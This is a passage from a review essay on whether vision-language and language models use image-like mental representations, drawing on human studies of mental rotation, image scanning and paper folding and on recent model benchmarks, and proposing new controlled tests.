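If only the angle between the two letters matters, pairs at 80 and 100 degrees should be as easy as pairs at 0 and 20, and pairs at 10 and 170 should be much harder than both. If only familiarity matters, pairs at 80 and 100 degrees should be hard despite the small angle between them. Average tilt is a rough control because a model may fail abruptly once one letter passes a certain tilt, so the analysis should also include each letter's tilt.

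Kosoy, Dahmani and colleagues (2025) came close to running this control in *Decoupling the Components of Geometric Understanding in Vision Language Models*. They showed Gemini 1.5 Pro six figures and asked it to pick the odd one out, which in some items was a mirror image of the others. In one version all six figures had the same orientation, so the task required no rotation. The model's accuracy still varied with that orientation. It nearly matched people when the figures were all at 90 degrees, did worse at other shared angles, and did worst when the figures had random orientations. People's accuracy barely changed. Orientation alone therefore affects the model's accuracy, and having to align the figures probably lowers it further. The evidence is thin, though, because the study used only four sets of figures for these versions and tested them on a model from 2024.

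Testing with unfamiliar objects is a second way to tell the explanations apart. A chain of cubes has no usual upright position, so if familiarity with upright letters were the whole cause, accuracy on new cube figures should not depend on the angle between them. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025) reports that image encoders were less accurate on Shepard and Metzler's kind of figure as the relative angle grew. But a large turn in depth also makes two pictures less alike, which would lower accuracy even for an encoder that does no rotation. A study that used new figures, turned them on the page as well as in depth, and varied the tilt of both figures in each pair would rule out most of these alternatives.

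### Flat and irregular curves

Other studies find no clear relationship between difficulty and accuracy. One is *PureSpace*, in which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generated abstract solid objects and asked models which of four pictures showed a given object after a rotation. In two further tasks, models had to identify the view from above and the piece that would complete a cube. The researchers concluded that the models lacked real spatial understanding.

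Every object turned by the same 45 degrees, however, so this isn't a flat rotation curve. "Difficulty" depended on the wrong options, which were unrelated objects in the easy version and copies with one corner moved in the hard version. On the rotation task, all four commercial models did worse on the hard version. GPT-5 fell from 40.3% to 31.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 31.8% to 26.0%, where guessing gives 25%. People scored 96.9% on the easy version and 90.6% on the hard one. The clearest reversals, where models did better on the hard version, came from the other tasks. GPT-4o, for example, scored 35.7% on easy views from above and 57.3% on hard ones.

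PureSpace is more useful for showing that a system can score well without rotating anything. Li and colleagues trained a small image network on the rotation questions. The network turned each picture into a vector and chose the option whose vector was nearest to that of the original object. It got 96.6% of the easy questions and 85.0% of the hard ones right, but was mostly near chance on the other two tasks. It learned to give similar vectors to two views of the same object 45 degrees apart, and has no step that performs a rotation.

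Li and colleagues also built a system in which one network estimates the object's shape, a graphics program draws that shape from the new angle, and a vision-language model picks the option that looks most like the drawing. With this system, GPT-4o reached 98.8% on easy rotation questions and 79.8% on hard ones. They infer that the models are weak at seeing the shapes, not at reasoning about them. But the system also performs the rotation, so the improvement could come from either the shape estimate or the rotation. The remaining errors on hard questions may occur because the model fails to match the drawing to the right option or because the network estimates the shape wrongly.

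*Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models*, by Prunty, Zhang and colleagues, reports accuracy by angle. The pictures showed a room from above, with a person and a symbol on the floor, such as a 6. The models had to identify the symbol as it looked to the person, or choose whether it was on the person's left or right. Imagining another viewpoint differs from imagining an object turning, but earlier studies found that people also take longer on these questions as the angle between their own viewpoint and the other person's increases.

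| Model and question | 0–45° | 45–90° | 90–135° | 135–180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, which symbol | 82% | 51% | 21% | 7% |
| GPT-4o, which symbol | 31% | 28% | 34% | 54% |
| o4-mini, which symbol | 45% | 28% | 32% | 57% |
| GPT-4o, left or right | 78% | 59% | 44% | 19% |
| o3, left or right | 61% | 56% | 50% | 66% |

GPT-4o-mini has the steepest slope in the table, but it probably did not rotate anything. A model that names the symbol as it appears in the picture will be right when it shares the person's viewpoint and wrong when the person stands opposite, where a 6 looks like a 9. GPT-4o's left-right scores fit the same strategy, since 19% is far below the 50% expected from guessing. But when asked about the symbol, GPT-4o did best at the largest angles. A single process that turns the scene in small steps would not produce opposite curves for two questions about the same kind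 of picture.

The reasoning models o4-mini and o3 tended to do better when the viewpoints were nearly aligned or nearly opposite than in between. Prunty and colleagues attribute this to mirroring rules, such as swapping left and right when the person faces the viewer, which works at 180 degrees but doesn't help at 100. When a question combined the symbol with its side, o3 scored 77%, 52%, 27% and 31% as the angle increased, so its advantage at nearly opposite viewpoints mostly disappeared.

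### Results from models released in 2026

All of these curves come from models released in 2024 or 2025. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a same-or-mirror curve by angle for a newer model. The closest results are from *Rotated, but How Far?* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, October 2026), which tested models on pairs of photographs of a product on a turntable. GPT-5.4 scored 97.9% at judging whether the product had turned, but 40.3% at judging whether the turn was less than, equal to or more than 90 degrees. On that second task, guessing would score 33.3%, people scored 93.3%, and GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 37.9%. The gap between the two models was larger when they had to classify the turn as small, medium or large, with GPT-4o scoring 42.0% and GPT-5.4 scoring 53.1%.

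Wang and colleagues also asked models for the exact angle. Three open models chose 0, 90 or 180 degrees on at least 91.8% of multiple-choice trials, although most of the true angles were different. They chose these angles on at least 97.5% of trials without the pictures, so the preference comes largely from the text of the question or from training. Running a same-or-mirror test without its pictures would be a simple way to look for a similar preference.

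Poor estimates of angle don't rule out mental rotation, because a process that turns an image in small steps and checks for a match after each one can work without an estimate of the total angle. People gave the exact angle on only 56.5% of trials, but their wrong answers tended to be close, such as 45 degrees when the correct angle was 30. Wang and colleagues found no such pattern in the models' answers.

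Models can also misjudge small turns. In *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 had to name the direction of six 15-degree turns, each in a different direction. It named one correctly and answered "right" four times. Six trials are too few to estimate its accuracy, but the errors are a reason to run the perception check on slightly tilted figures as well as aligned ones.

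## Image scanning and subjects who already know the expected result

In an image-scanning test, a person pictures a scene, concentrates on one part of it and then finds another part. The experimenter measures whether more distant parts take longer to find. Pylyshyn says this increase in time with distance is probably the most cited result in research on picture-like images, and he explains it without appealing to mental images.

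### The island map

Kosslyn, Reiser and Ball (1978), in *Visual Images Preserve Metric Spatial Information*, drew a map of an imaginary island with seven landmarks, including a hut, a well and a lake. The landmarks form 21 pairs, each a different distance apart. Eleven students redrew the map from memory until every landmark was within 0.64 cm of its true position. They then pictured the map and focused on a landmark named by a recording. A few seconds later they heard a second word. If it named another landmark, they imagined a black speck flying straight to it and pressed a button when the speck arrived. On half the trials the word named something that wasn't on the map, such as a bench, and they pressed a different button.

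Response time rose linearly with distance, and the correlation across the 21 pairs was 0.97. The students made errors on 1.3% of trials.

Longer routes on a map often pass more landmarks, so a person working through a stored list might also take longer over distant pairs. Kosslyn and colleagues tested this in a separate experiment. Twelve students pictured three letters on a line and scanned from one end to a target letter. The target was about 5, 10 or 15 cm away, with zero, one or two letters in between, and every combination occurred equally often. Scanning took longer with greater distance and with more intervening letters, and neither effect depended on the other. If the students had been working through a plain ordered list, only the number of intervening letters should have affected their times.

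The distance effect depended on the instructions. Another 11 students learned the same map but only had to decide, as fast as they could, whether the second landmark was on it. Their times had a correlation of 0.09 with distance. Kosslyn and colleagues concluded that distance increases response times only when people consult the image. A further 11 students zoomed in on the first landmark until the rest of the island was out of view, and had to "see" the second landmark before answering. This group's instructions didn't mention a speck or scanning, yet their times had a correlation of 0.89 with distance.

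### Pylyshyn's objection

According to Pylyshyn's tacit-knowledge account, people know that a speck takes longer to cross a wider gap, and they time their answers to match. Similarly, someone who is asked to imagine a performance of the *Minute Waltz* and finishes in ten seconds hasn't done what the experimenter asked. Response times could therefore rise linearly with distance whatever the format of the image.

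Pylyshyn proposed a test for this, which he calls cognitive penetrability. If a pattern comes from what people believe about the imagined situation, it should change when the experimenter changes those beliefs or the instructions. He and Liam Bannon showed subjects a map with a light at each location. Whenever one light came on, another went out. The subjects then imagined this map and pressed a button when they could "see" the newly lit place. Their response times did not depend on the distance between the two places. In another experiment, people focused on one place, looked at a second, and gave the compass direction from the second back to the first. Distance again had no effect on response time.

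These experiments show that people can shift between imagined places without scanning the space between them. They are weaker evidence against the claim that images have a spatial layout, because Kosslyn's theory already allowed for a "blink", in which a new image replaces the old one. In the compass task, directions to nearby landmarks may also have been harder to judge, because a small error in a remembered position changes them more than it changes directions to distant landmarks. That difficulty could have offset any extra time needed to scan longer distances.

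In 1981, Pylyshyn argued that instructions could alter mental rotation as well as scanning. By 2002 he thought rotation was probably unaffected by them, so the tacit-knowledge objection applies more strongly to scanning.

### A task that never mentions scanning

Other critics thought that subjects guess the hypothesis from the instructions or from unspoken cues and time their button presses to match. *Mental extrapolation in patterns constructed from memory* (Pinker, Choate and Finke, 1984) attributes this objection to Intons-Peterson and to Mitchell and Richman, among others. Pylyshyn's tacit knowledge objection doesn't require subjects to guess the hypothesis, only to know what it is like to look across a map. None of the students in the island experiment reported suspecting the hypothesis, which counts against the guessing objection but not against Pylyshyn's.

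*Different cognitive processes in two image-scanning paradigms*, by Borst, Kosslyn and Denis, says that a better scanning task must hide the experimenter's interest in time and distance and not invite people to imitate seeing. Ronald Finke and Steven Pinker designed such a task in 1982. Their subjects saw a few dots, then a blank field, and then an arrow in an unexpected place. They had to decide whether the arrow pointed at any of the vanished dots. The instructions didn't mention images or scanning, but response time still rose with the distance between the arrow and the dot.

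Pinker and colleagues repeated the task with 45 students. Between 1.5 and 12 cm, each extra centimeter added about 19 milliseconds to response time. In earlier work, Finke and Pinker had found that the effect of distance disappeared when people knew in advance where the arrow would appear. These people could work out each dot's direction beforehand and compare it with the arrow's.

To find out whether expectations could explain the results, Pinker and colleagues described the experiment to 48 other students and asked them to predict the response times and errors. These students correctly predicted that response times would rise linearly with distance. But they didn't predict that people would be slow, and wrong 37% of the time, when the tip of the arrow was on the remembered dot. They also expected errors to increase with distance, but errors were most common at the shortest distances and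 roughly constant beyond 3 cm.

Pylyshyn had objected that people looking at a real surface could use its geometry. Pinker and colleagues therefore ran a version in which 16 students memorized three dots and kept their eyes closed. A recording described each arrow by its direction on a clock face and two coordinates, such as "2 o'clock, 3, 7". Answers took about six seconds. Times rose over the three longest distances, but answers at the shortest distance were slower than at the two middle distances, so only three points support a rising line.

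Pylyshyn also suggested that people might simulate movement out of habit, even when nothing in the task calls for it. Pinker and colleagues conceded that their data couldn't rule this out, but asked why anyone would develop the habit when a direct calculation is available. If the arrow is at (xₐ, yₐ) and the dot at (x_d, y_d), the direction from arrow to dot is

arctan[(y_d − yₐ) / (x_d − xₐ)]

and comparing that with the arrow's own direction takes no longer for a distant dot. In 2002 Pylyshyn accepted that tacit knowledge might not be the only explanation for the arrow results. He thought that attention, memory or the visual system might be responsible, rather than the format of images.

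Results from the arrow task don't automatically support conclusions about the map task. Borst and colleagues gave both tasks to the same people and found no consistent relationship between their slopes in the two. They concluded that people mainly move the image in the map task, but mainly move their attention across it in the arrow task. Borst and Kosslyn (2008) found that people who scanned visible displays quickly also scanned imagined ones quickly, and took this as evidence that images and perceptions have similar representations. Tacit knowledge could also explain this correlation, but only if people know how fast they themselves scan.

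### Why the objection is stronger for language models

The training text of a large language model very probably includes the island experiment. Macmillan's *Mentally Scanning Images*, a figure from an introductory psychology textbook, gives the map and the result. *Theories of Mental Representation*, a chapter of an open online textbook, explains the straight line on the graph. The disguised task is also public. Cedrus' *Spontaneous Imagery Scanning in Mental Extrapolation* describes the procedure and what Finke and Pinker wanted to find out.

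Pylyshyn said his objection did not depend on people knowing the results of psychology experiments, which most people don't. With a language model, knowledge of those results is a serious alternative explanation. The model has also learned from many descriptions of journeys in which longer distances take more time.

One of Pinker and colleagues' replies also fails for models. They pointed out that a subject would have to work out the distance before faking the slope, without enough time and without pencil and paper. A model that receives coordinates can calculate the distance in a line of text.

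McCarty and Morales wrote new items for their imagery test so that a model could not recall the answers from its training data. In a scanning test, however, a model could know the general rule that longer distances take longer to scan, and that rule applies to a new island as well as a familiar one. The model's report of how long it took to cross the island would therefore be worthless as evidence of scanning, because it could have worked out the answer from the rule.

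It is less clear whether this knowledge would affect measures such as accuracy or the number of reasoning tokens. A model would have to get distant items wrong, or write more about them, because it knows that people take longer to scan to them. A model could do this if it imitates how people write about long routes, but this needs testing.

### Existing work on models

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published an image-scanning test of a language model or a vision-language model. The closest study is *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (2026), which uses the number of reasoning tokens as a stand-in for reaction time when a model looks for a target among other items. It measures how the token count changes with the number of items, not with the distance between them. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) describes text-only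 imagery tasks that cover mental rotation, paper folding and perspective-taking, but not scanning.

### A proposed scanning test

The design below is a proposal, and its predictions are untested. It adapts the eyes-closed arrow task because that version can be given in words and includes no instruction to scan.

Each item has a new layout of six landmarks, some red and some blue, with two-digit coordinates. The question is whether an arrow with a given position and direction points at a red landmark. Suppose a red landmark is at (72, 81) and the arrow points 3 units right for every 4 units up. The landmark is 60 units away from an arrow at (36, 33) and 20 units away from one at (60, 65). The landmark, the direction and the number of digits are the same in both items, so only the distance changes.

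Zero, one or two blue landmarks can lie on the line between the arrow and the red one. With distances of 20, 40 and 60 units, this gives nine combinations, as in Kosslyn and colleagues' experiment with letters. Each layout should have six landmarks in total, of which one, two or three are red, which raises the number of combinations to 27. A hundred layouts for each would make 2,700 items with the answer "yes". There should be as many with the answer "no", in which blue landmarks lie on the arrow's line just as often and red ones are just as near.

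The main measure would be the number of reasoning tokens on correct "yes" answers, along with accuracy. The table shows how each change should affect the token count, assuming that the model works out the answer in its written reasoning.

| How the model solves the item | Greater distance | More blue landmarks on the line | More red landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans an image-like layout in small steps | More tokens | Probably more | Little change |
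| Calculates directions from a list of coordinates | No change | No change | More tokens |
| Writes out points along the line one by one | More tokens | Little change | Perhaps more |
| Imitates published human results | More tokens | Perhaps more | Unclear |

Larger distances also involve larger numbers. To check the landmark from (36, 33), a model can compare 36 × 4 with 48 × 3, while from (60, 65) it can compare 12 × 4 with 16 × 3. If the larger products take more tokens, calculation alone will produce a slope. The researcher should give the model the same comparisons as plain arithmetic, without a map, and see how much of the slope remains.

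A picture version would show the landmarks in one image and the arrow in another. In the human task, the dots vanished before people saw the arrow, but a model can generally keep using the first image while it answers. A slope could therefore reflect how the model processes a picture that is still available rather than how it remembers one.

A text version could also describe the layout through relations, such as "the well is 40 paces east of the hut". Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, found that language models stored such relations mainly as links between pairs and combined them when a question required it, rather than placing everything in one coordinate system. Their tasks involved family trees, orderings and similar structures, not maps. If models treat maps this way, difficulty should depend on the number of links between two landmarks, and changing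 40 paces to 80 should make no difference.

### Controls for prior knowledge

In a separate conversation, the researcher should describe the experiment to the model and ask it to predict human response times for every combination, as Pinker and colleagues asked their students to do. If the model predicts that response times rise with distance but its own token counts stay flat, it can state the expected result but does not reproduce it. If both rise with distance, imitation remains possible. If the details differ, for example if the model predicts that blue landmarks affect response times but they have no effect on its token counts, that would be evidence against simple imitation.

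A more direct control, based on Pylyshyn's own criterion, would be to tell the model falsely, before the test, that people answer this kind of question faster when the landmark is further away. If the model's slope then shrank or reversed, its beliefs about the task would be shaping the result. An unchanged slope would count against imitation, but less strongly, because a single false sentence may not override what the model learned in training.

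The researcher could also give the arrow's position before the landmarks. People lose the distance effect when they know the position in advance, and a model that scans only when necessary might do the same. But this finding is in the published literature, so the researcher should ask about it in the prediction control too.

### Outcomes that would settle little

A drop in accuracy with distance would be hard to interpret, especially in the picture version, because a model that knows which landmarks are near each other but has a poor overall map would do worse on distant landmarks without scanning anything. *Thinking in Space* (2024) reports that multimodal models remember the local layout of filmed spaces better than the overall layout. Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy on questions about relative distance rose from 46% to 56% when it drew its own map on a grid before answering, and reached 66%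 with a correct map.

Extra errors at the shortest distances would resemble the pattern that Pinker and colleagues' students failed to predict, but they wouldn't show that the model uses an image. Pinker and colleagues calculated that misplacing a dot 3.8 cm away by 0.64 cm shifts its direction by about 9.5 degrees. The shift would be the same if the model stored the dot's position as a pair of slightly wrong coordinates.

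Questions that compare positions, such as whether the well is further north than the hut, would be a poor test of image scanning. *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023) found that a model comparing numbers or animal sizes generally became more confident as the difference grew. Greater distance would likewise make position questions easier, which could hide any added difficulty from scanning further.

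As in a rotation test, a token count that stayed flat as distance increased would be weak evidence if the model wrote only a line or two of reasoning. A rising count would be just as ambiguous if the reasoning listed coordinates one pair at a time along the arrow's path, because the model would be moving in small steps through a list of numbers rather than an image.

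## Paper folding and other multi-step transformations

Mental rotation and image-scanning tests vary the size of a single transformation, while folding tests chain several, each acting on the result of the last. The solver must track the order of the steps and everything each step moves.

### Folding a cube

Shepard and Feng (1972), in *A chronometric study of mental paper folding*, showed people six connected squares, the flat pattern of an unfolded cube. Two of the squares had an arrow on one edge. People decided as quickly as they could whether the arrows would meet if the pattern were folded back into a cube. Decisions took between 2 and about 15 seconds, and the time rose linearly with the number of squares each fold would move, added up over all the folds.

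Suppose four of the squares form a row, with the base of the cube at one end and the other two squares attached to the sides of the base. If one arrow is on the outer edge of the base and the other is at the far end of the row, bringing them together takes three folds, which move three, two and then one square, for a total of six. If the arrows are instead on a side square and on the square next to the base in the row, two folds are enough. They move one square and three squares, for a total of four.

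A person folding a mental image would carry along everything beyond the crease, so a larger total of moved squares should take longer. But a program that kept a list of the squares' coordinates would also have to update every square that moved. The total matters less to a solver that follows only the two edges with arrows. Such a solver needs three updates for the first pattern and two for the second. In *A Computational Model for Reasoning About the Paper Folding Task*, Ainooson and Kunda describe an earlier computer model that takes roughly this shortcut. The times suggest that people move the whole pattern, but don't show whether they hold it as an image or as a list.

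### Punched holes and the reflection rule

The standard Paper Folding Test, which Ruth Ekstrom and colleagues published in 1976, is a different task. Drawings show a square sheet as someone folds it up to three times and punches a hole through it. The test-taker then picks which of five drawings shows the sheet after unfolding. The test has 20 items and a six-minute limit, and it produces a score rather than a response time for each item. Most "paper folding" tests for AI models use this version.

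The hole-punch test has an exact symbolic solution. A fold along the line x = c lays the points (x, y) and (2c − x, y) on top of each other, because they are equally far from the crease. A fold along y = d does the same for (x, y) and (x, 2d − y). To find the holes, the solver undoes the folds, starting with the last, and adds the mirror image of every hole found so far. Take an 8-by-8 sheet folded along x = 4 and then along y = 4, with a punch at (1, 2):

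```
punch:        (1, 2)
undo y = 4:   (1, 2)  (1, 6)
undo x = 4:   (1, 2)  (1, 6)  (7, 2)  (7, 6)
```

When a sequence includes a diagonal fold, a program also has to test whether each mirror point was on the folded paper before adding a hole there. Folding the top right corner onto the bottom left along x + y = 8 pairs (x, y) with (8 − y, 8 − x) and leaves a triangle. A second fold, from right to left along x = 4, covers only part of that triangle. A punch at (2, 1) goes through the new flap because its mirror point, (6, 1), was on the triangle, so the sheet opens with four holes. A punch at (1, 2) makes only two holes, since (7, 2) was outside the triangle and the flap doesn't cover the punched point.

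A program can also solve the test using only pictures. Ainooson and Kunda's program stores each layer of paper as a grid of pixels. It flips the flap at each fold, punches every layer, reverses the folds and picks the option with the most matching pixels. It got all 20 items right, though Ainooson and Kunda do not offer it as a model of how people think.

So we can't infer the format of a system's representation from a correct answer, or from the fact that items with more folds are harder. Each complete fold doubles the number of layers, so three folds can produce eight holes. With more folds, a coordinate solver has more points to reflect and Ainooson and Kunda's program has more images to store.

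A better comparison would keep the number of folds and holes the same and change how much paper moves. Folding the sheet along x = 6 moves a quarter of it and folding along x = 4 moves half, but reflecting a hole takes the same arithmetic in both cases. If a model wrote more reasoning tokens for the larger flap, it would probably be updating more than the holes, although it could still be doing so in a list rather than an image. This comparison is a proposal, but existing studies offer another kind of evidence in the mistakes that models make.

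### MentalBlackboard

In *MentalBlackboard*, Yilmaz, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave models a harder hole-punch test with open answers instead of multiple choice. In the prediction task, a model follows a sheet through up to four folds, or through a mix of folds and rotations of the folded sheet. It then lists the unfolding steps and gives the shape, size, location and direction of every hole in the open sheet. The folds come as a video, a series of images or a grid of characters. An answer is an exact match only if every detail of every hole is right.

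The text version leaves out the direction of the holes, which makes it easier. Yilmaz and colleagues therefore rescored the other two versions ignoring direction, using the 315 problems that all three share.

| Model and scoring | Video | Images | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, all details | 8.0% | 10.5% | n/a |
| o3, without direction | 15.9% | 19.1% | 25.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, all details | 1.2% | 2.5% | n/a |
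| Claude Opus 4.1, without direction | 2.9% | 4.4% | 17.5% |

Ignoring direction reduces o3's advantage on text over images from 14.6 points to 6.0, so more than half of the original gap came from the easier scoring. Claude Opus 4.1 still does 13 points better on text, possibly because it misread the folds in the pictures. In a preliminary check, several models had trouble reading the location and direction of holes, so Yilmaz and colleagues supplied those details in words with every problem, but the models still had to recognize the folds themselves. GPT-5.1, the newest model in the study, scored only 3.2% on text.

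Yilmaz and colleagues contrast o3's score of 25% on text with its 71.6% on a task that they say requires no visualization. In that task, the model sees a sheet folded, punched and opened. It then sees the same folds with one property of the holes changed, and has to work out the new result. If that property is size or shape, the model can copy the first result and change the size or shape of the holes.

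The two percentages are not directly comparable because the second task uses images and at most two steps. On image prediction problems with equally short sequences, o3 scored 21.7%, about 50 points below its score on the second task. This gap shows that o3 could often reuse a worked example when it could not produce the result from scratch, but it does not show which part of producing the result was too hard.

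People scored 75% on these short sequences in all three formats, while o3 scored 40.6% on the text version. But each human score comes from only 16 answers, so its 95% interval runs from about 50% to 90%.

#### Right steps, wrong holes

On the video problems, o3 listed the correct unfolding steps 24.3% of the time but got all the holes right only 8.0% of the time. Results for single folds help explain the difference. After one vertical fold, o3 always gave the right unfolding step and the right position, shape and size for every hole. It got only 56% of these problems completely right, so all its errors were in the direction the holes pointed. Direction follows a simple rule, since a triangular hole that points at an angle θ, measured from the right, has a mirror image across a vertical crease that points at 180° − θ.

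Diagonal folds were much harder for o3, which gave the right unfolding step for 6% of them and never got all the details right. Claude Opus 4.1 gave the right step for 45% of diagonal folds but for none of the horizontal ones, so the two models did not have trouble with the same folds. Rotating the folded sheet also cut o3's success rate at naming the unfolding step for a vertical fold from 100% to 37.5%.

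Models often produced too many holes. In 12.8% of o3's video answers and 16.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's, this happened on sheets with uneven layers, like the diagonal example above, because the models mirrored holes onto areas with no paper.

A model's list of steps is not always a reliable guide to how it found the holes. On the text problems, Claude Opus 4.1 got all the holes right 55 times but listed the correct steps only 48 times, so at least seven correct sets of holes came with an incorrect list. The model may have listed the right folds in the wrong order, which does not change the holes when the creases are x = 4 and y = 4. Or it may have found the holes without using the steps it listed.

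#### Planning the folds

In the planning task, a model sees the unfolded sheet with its holes and has to work backward to a given number of folds and one or two punches that would produce them. Different folds can lead to the same holes, so Yilmaz and colleagues ran each answer through their folding simulator and checked whether the holes matched. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, solving 10% of the 400 problems, and o3 solved 9.5%. Claude Opus 4.1's score fell from 23% with one fold to 0% with four, while o3 scored 9% with one fold, 20% with two and 3% with four.

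Most wrong plans produced too few holes, partly because models used fewer folds than the problem required. Planning also involves searching through possible folds, so a model could plan badly even if it could work out the result of any particular plan.

### Multiple-choice folding tests

*SpatialViz-Bench* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2025) includes a hole-punch task and two tasks that require matching flat patterns with cubes. Its human baseline came from eight graduate students in mechanical engineering and computer science, selected for strong spatial reasoning. The students had unlimited time but no scratch paper.

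| Task | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Punched holes | 93.8% | 43.3% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Choosing the flat pattern for a cube | 75.0% | 34.2% (o1) |
| Working from a flat pattern to the cube | 72.9% | 40.8% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |

Most models scored close to chance on the hole-punch task. The random baseline was 19.2% on that task and 25.1% on the whole benchmark, and o1's 28.3% is hard to distinguish from the 25.1% baseline. The students had no scratch paper, but the models had something similar because they could write out their reasoning.

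Wang and colleagues also compared answers with and without written reasoning. Reasoning lowered the overall accuracy of 12 of the 14 open models tested both ways. Kimi-VL's Instruct model, for example, dropped from 32.4% to 23.9%. The researchers suggest that writing an explanation interferes with these models' visual judgment, while the leading closed models can benefit from it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 26.9% to 32.5%, but two of the four closed models in the comparison lost about four points each.

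The drop is weak evidence about folding because it covers all 12 tasks in the benchmark, and Wang and colleagues found it mainly in tasks such as rotating solid objects and matching different views of them. It is also weak evidence about whether models use image-like representations. A model might lose such a representation when it has to put it into words, but it might equally describe the picture wrongly and then reason from that description.

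Multiple choice can make a folding test easier than it looks. *Mind the Gap* (Stogiannidis, McDonagh and Tsaftaris, 2025) offered three choices: the correct sheet, a sheet with a hole missing and a mirrored sheet. A solver who only counted the holes could rule out one choice and get 50% by guessing between the other two. The best model tested scored 46%, and GPT-4o and o1 scored about 36%, so most of the models did not use even this shortcut successfully.

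### Origami and impossible folds

*GamiBench* (2026) uses origami patterns with many more creases. A model receives a flat crease pattern and chooses which of four folded shapes it makes, or answers that the pattern is impossible to fold. The benchmark has 186 valid patterns and 186 impossible ones. GPT-5 did best on the valid patterns, with 64.0%.

The benchmark measures viewpoint consistency by repeating each question a model answers correctly, with the correct shape drawn from another side. The score is the percentage of these repeat questions that the model answers correctly. Because the three wrong choices stay the same, a model that had good reason to reject them the first time can do so again without recognizing the correct shape from its new side. A high score therefore doesn't show that the model has a stable three-dimensional representation of the shape.

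A second measure, the impossible fold selection rate, is the percentage of valid patterns that a model wrongly calls impossible. It needs to be read alongside accuracy on impossible patterns, since a model that never answers "impossible" has a perfect rate of 0%. According to the results table, GPT-5 called about 25% of valid patterns impossible but only 6% to 11% of the impossible ones, so its answer of "impossible" was no sign that a pattern couldn't be folded. Some impossible patterns can also be detected by counting creases, without a mental image, because in a pattern that folds flat, the numbers of upward and downward creases that meet at any interior point must differ by two.

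These results may be unreliable because the paper's text doesn't match its table. The text gives GPT-5 a viewpoint consistency of 65% to 70%, while the table gives 88% to 89%. The text also reports that models did 10% to 15% better on patterns with fewer than 40 creases, but the table shows almost no difference. Averaged over all 21 models, the table's scores are 38.9% for those patterns and 38.7% for the more complex ones.

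All of the folding scores above come from models released in 2025 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to what newer models can do. The MentisOculi benchmark has its own paper-folding task for testing whether pictures of the intermediate steps would help.

### Sorting the errors

Wang and colleagues sorted four models' errors into six categories and attributed nearly 60% of them to faulty perception or faulty spatial transformation. Two people independently labeled a sample of 100 errors and agreed closely (a kappa of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). But these figures cover the whole benchmark, not just paper folding. On a hole-punch test, a program can sort most errors by calculating the answer each mistake would produce.

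Most of the mistakes are misread images, wrong fold orders, wrong reflections or missing holes. The table shows an example of each for the sheet folded along x + y = 8, then along x = 4, and punched at (2, 1).

| Error | What the model does | Holes in its answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Undoes x = 4, then the diagonal | (2, 1), (6, 1), (7, 2), (7, 6) |
| Misread image | Sees the punch at (3, 1) | (3, 1), (5, 1), (7, 3), (7, 5) |
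| Wrong fold order | Undoes the diagonal first | (2, 1), (6, 1), (1, 6), (7, 6) |
| Wrong reflection | Sends (2, 1) to (5, 1) instead of (6, 1) | (2, 1), (5, 1), (7, 3), (7, 6) |
| Lost hole | Forgets (6, 1) before undoing the diagonal | (2, 1), (7, 6) |

The researcher can sort each wrong answer as follows:

1. In a separate conversation, show the model the same pictures and ask only for the folds, their order and the position of the punch. If it gets any of these wrong, give it the original problem again with the correct details in words. If it now succeeds, count the error as a misread image.
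2. If the model read the pictures correctly, calculate the holes that would result from undoing the folds in every wrong order. If one of these patterns matches the answer, count it as the wrong fold order.
3. If no order matches, look for holes in the wrong place or pointing the wrong way, and count these as wrong reflections. Extra holes on paper that wasn't there belong here too, but deserve a separate tally because they were so common in MentalBlackboard.
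4. If every hole in the answer is correct but some are missing, count the error as a lost hole.

The reading check has to come first because different errors can produce the same answer. A model that mistook the second fold for one along y = 4 would answer (2, 1) and (7, 6), as would a model that lost a hole. The program should also discard problems on which two kinds of error always produce the same answer. With creases at x = 4 and y = 4, for example, undoing the folds in the wrong order gives the correct answer, so the error would go unnoticed.

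Misread images indicate a problem with vision, whatever format the model uses afterwards. The other errors are more relevant to format but don't settle it, since a model could lose a hole either because an image faded or because it left an item off a list. A more informative test would hold the number of holes constant and check whether the model lost them more often as the folds moved more paper.

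Asking the model to write down the holes after every step would make its errors easier to sort. But it would also push the model towards solving the problem with a written list, even if it would otherwise have used another method. The main test should therefore require only the final holes.

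## Tests given only in words or characters

A model that fails a folding or rotation test may have misread the pictures. Researchers can rule that out by describing a figure in words instead of showing it, as in the umbrella item, or by laying out a pattern as rows of characters. But a model may still rely on what it learned from pictures in training, and it can misread rows of characters too.

### What people find in an imagined figure

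The umbrella item grew out of a dispute about whether people can discover anything new in a mental image. In 1985, Chambers and Reisberg showed people ambiguous drawings, such as one that looks like either a duck or a rabbit. People who had seen one animal then pictured the drawing and tried to find the other. None succeeded until they drew the figure from memory and looked at the result. Chambers and Reisberg concluded that a mental image contains only an interpretation, such as "duck", with no raw shape to reinterpret.

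Finke and colleagues tried to refute this explanation. In their first experiment, 12 students closed their eyes and mentally combined six pairs of simple patterns, for example by laying an X over an H so that the ends met. That figure contains a butterfly, a bow tie, four triangles and the letter M, among other things. The students named every new form they could find, then drew the figure and searched the drawing for more.

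| New forms reported | In the image | Only in the drawing |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric, such as a triangle | 120 | 11 |
| Symbolic, such as an M or a butterfly | 39 | 31 |

The students found most of the geometric forms with their eyes closed, but missed many of the letters and objects until they could look at a drawing. The drawing always came second, so they also had more time to find the letters and objects. In *Can Images Be Rotated and Inspected?*, Slezak questions on methodological grounds whether Finke and colleagues refuted Chambers and Reisberg.

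The M is more useful than the butterfly for testing representational format. It consists of the H's two uprights and the upper halves of the X's diagonals. A grid of filled cells already contains those halves. A list that describes the X as two full diagonals does not, so a solver using the list must calculate where the diagonals cross and split them there. Forms that include only part of a stroke should therefore take this solver more work than forms made of whole strokes.

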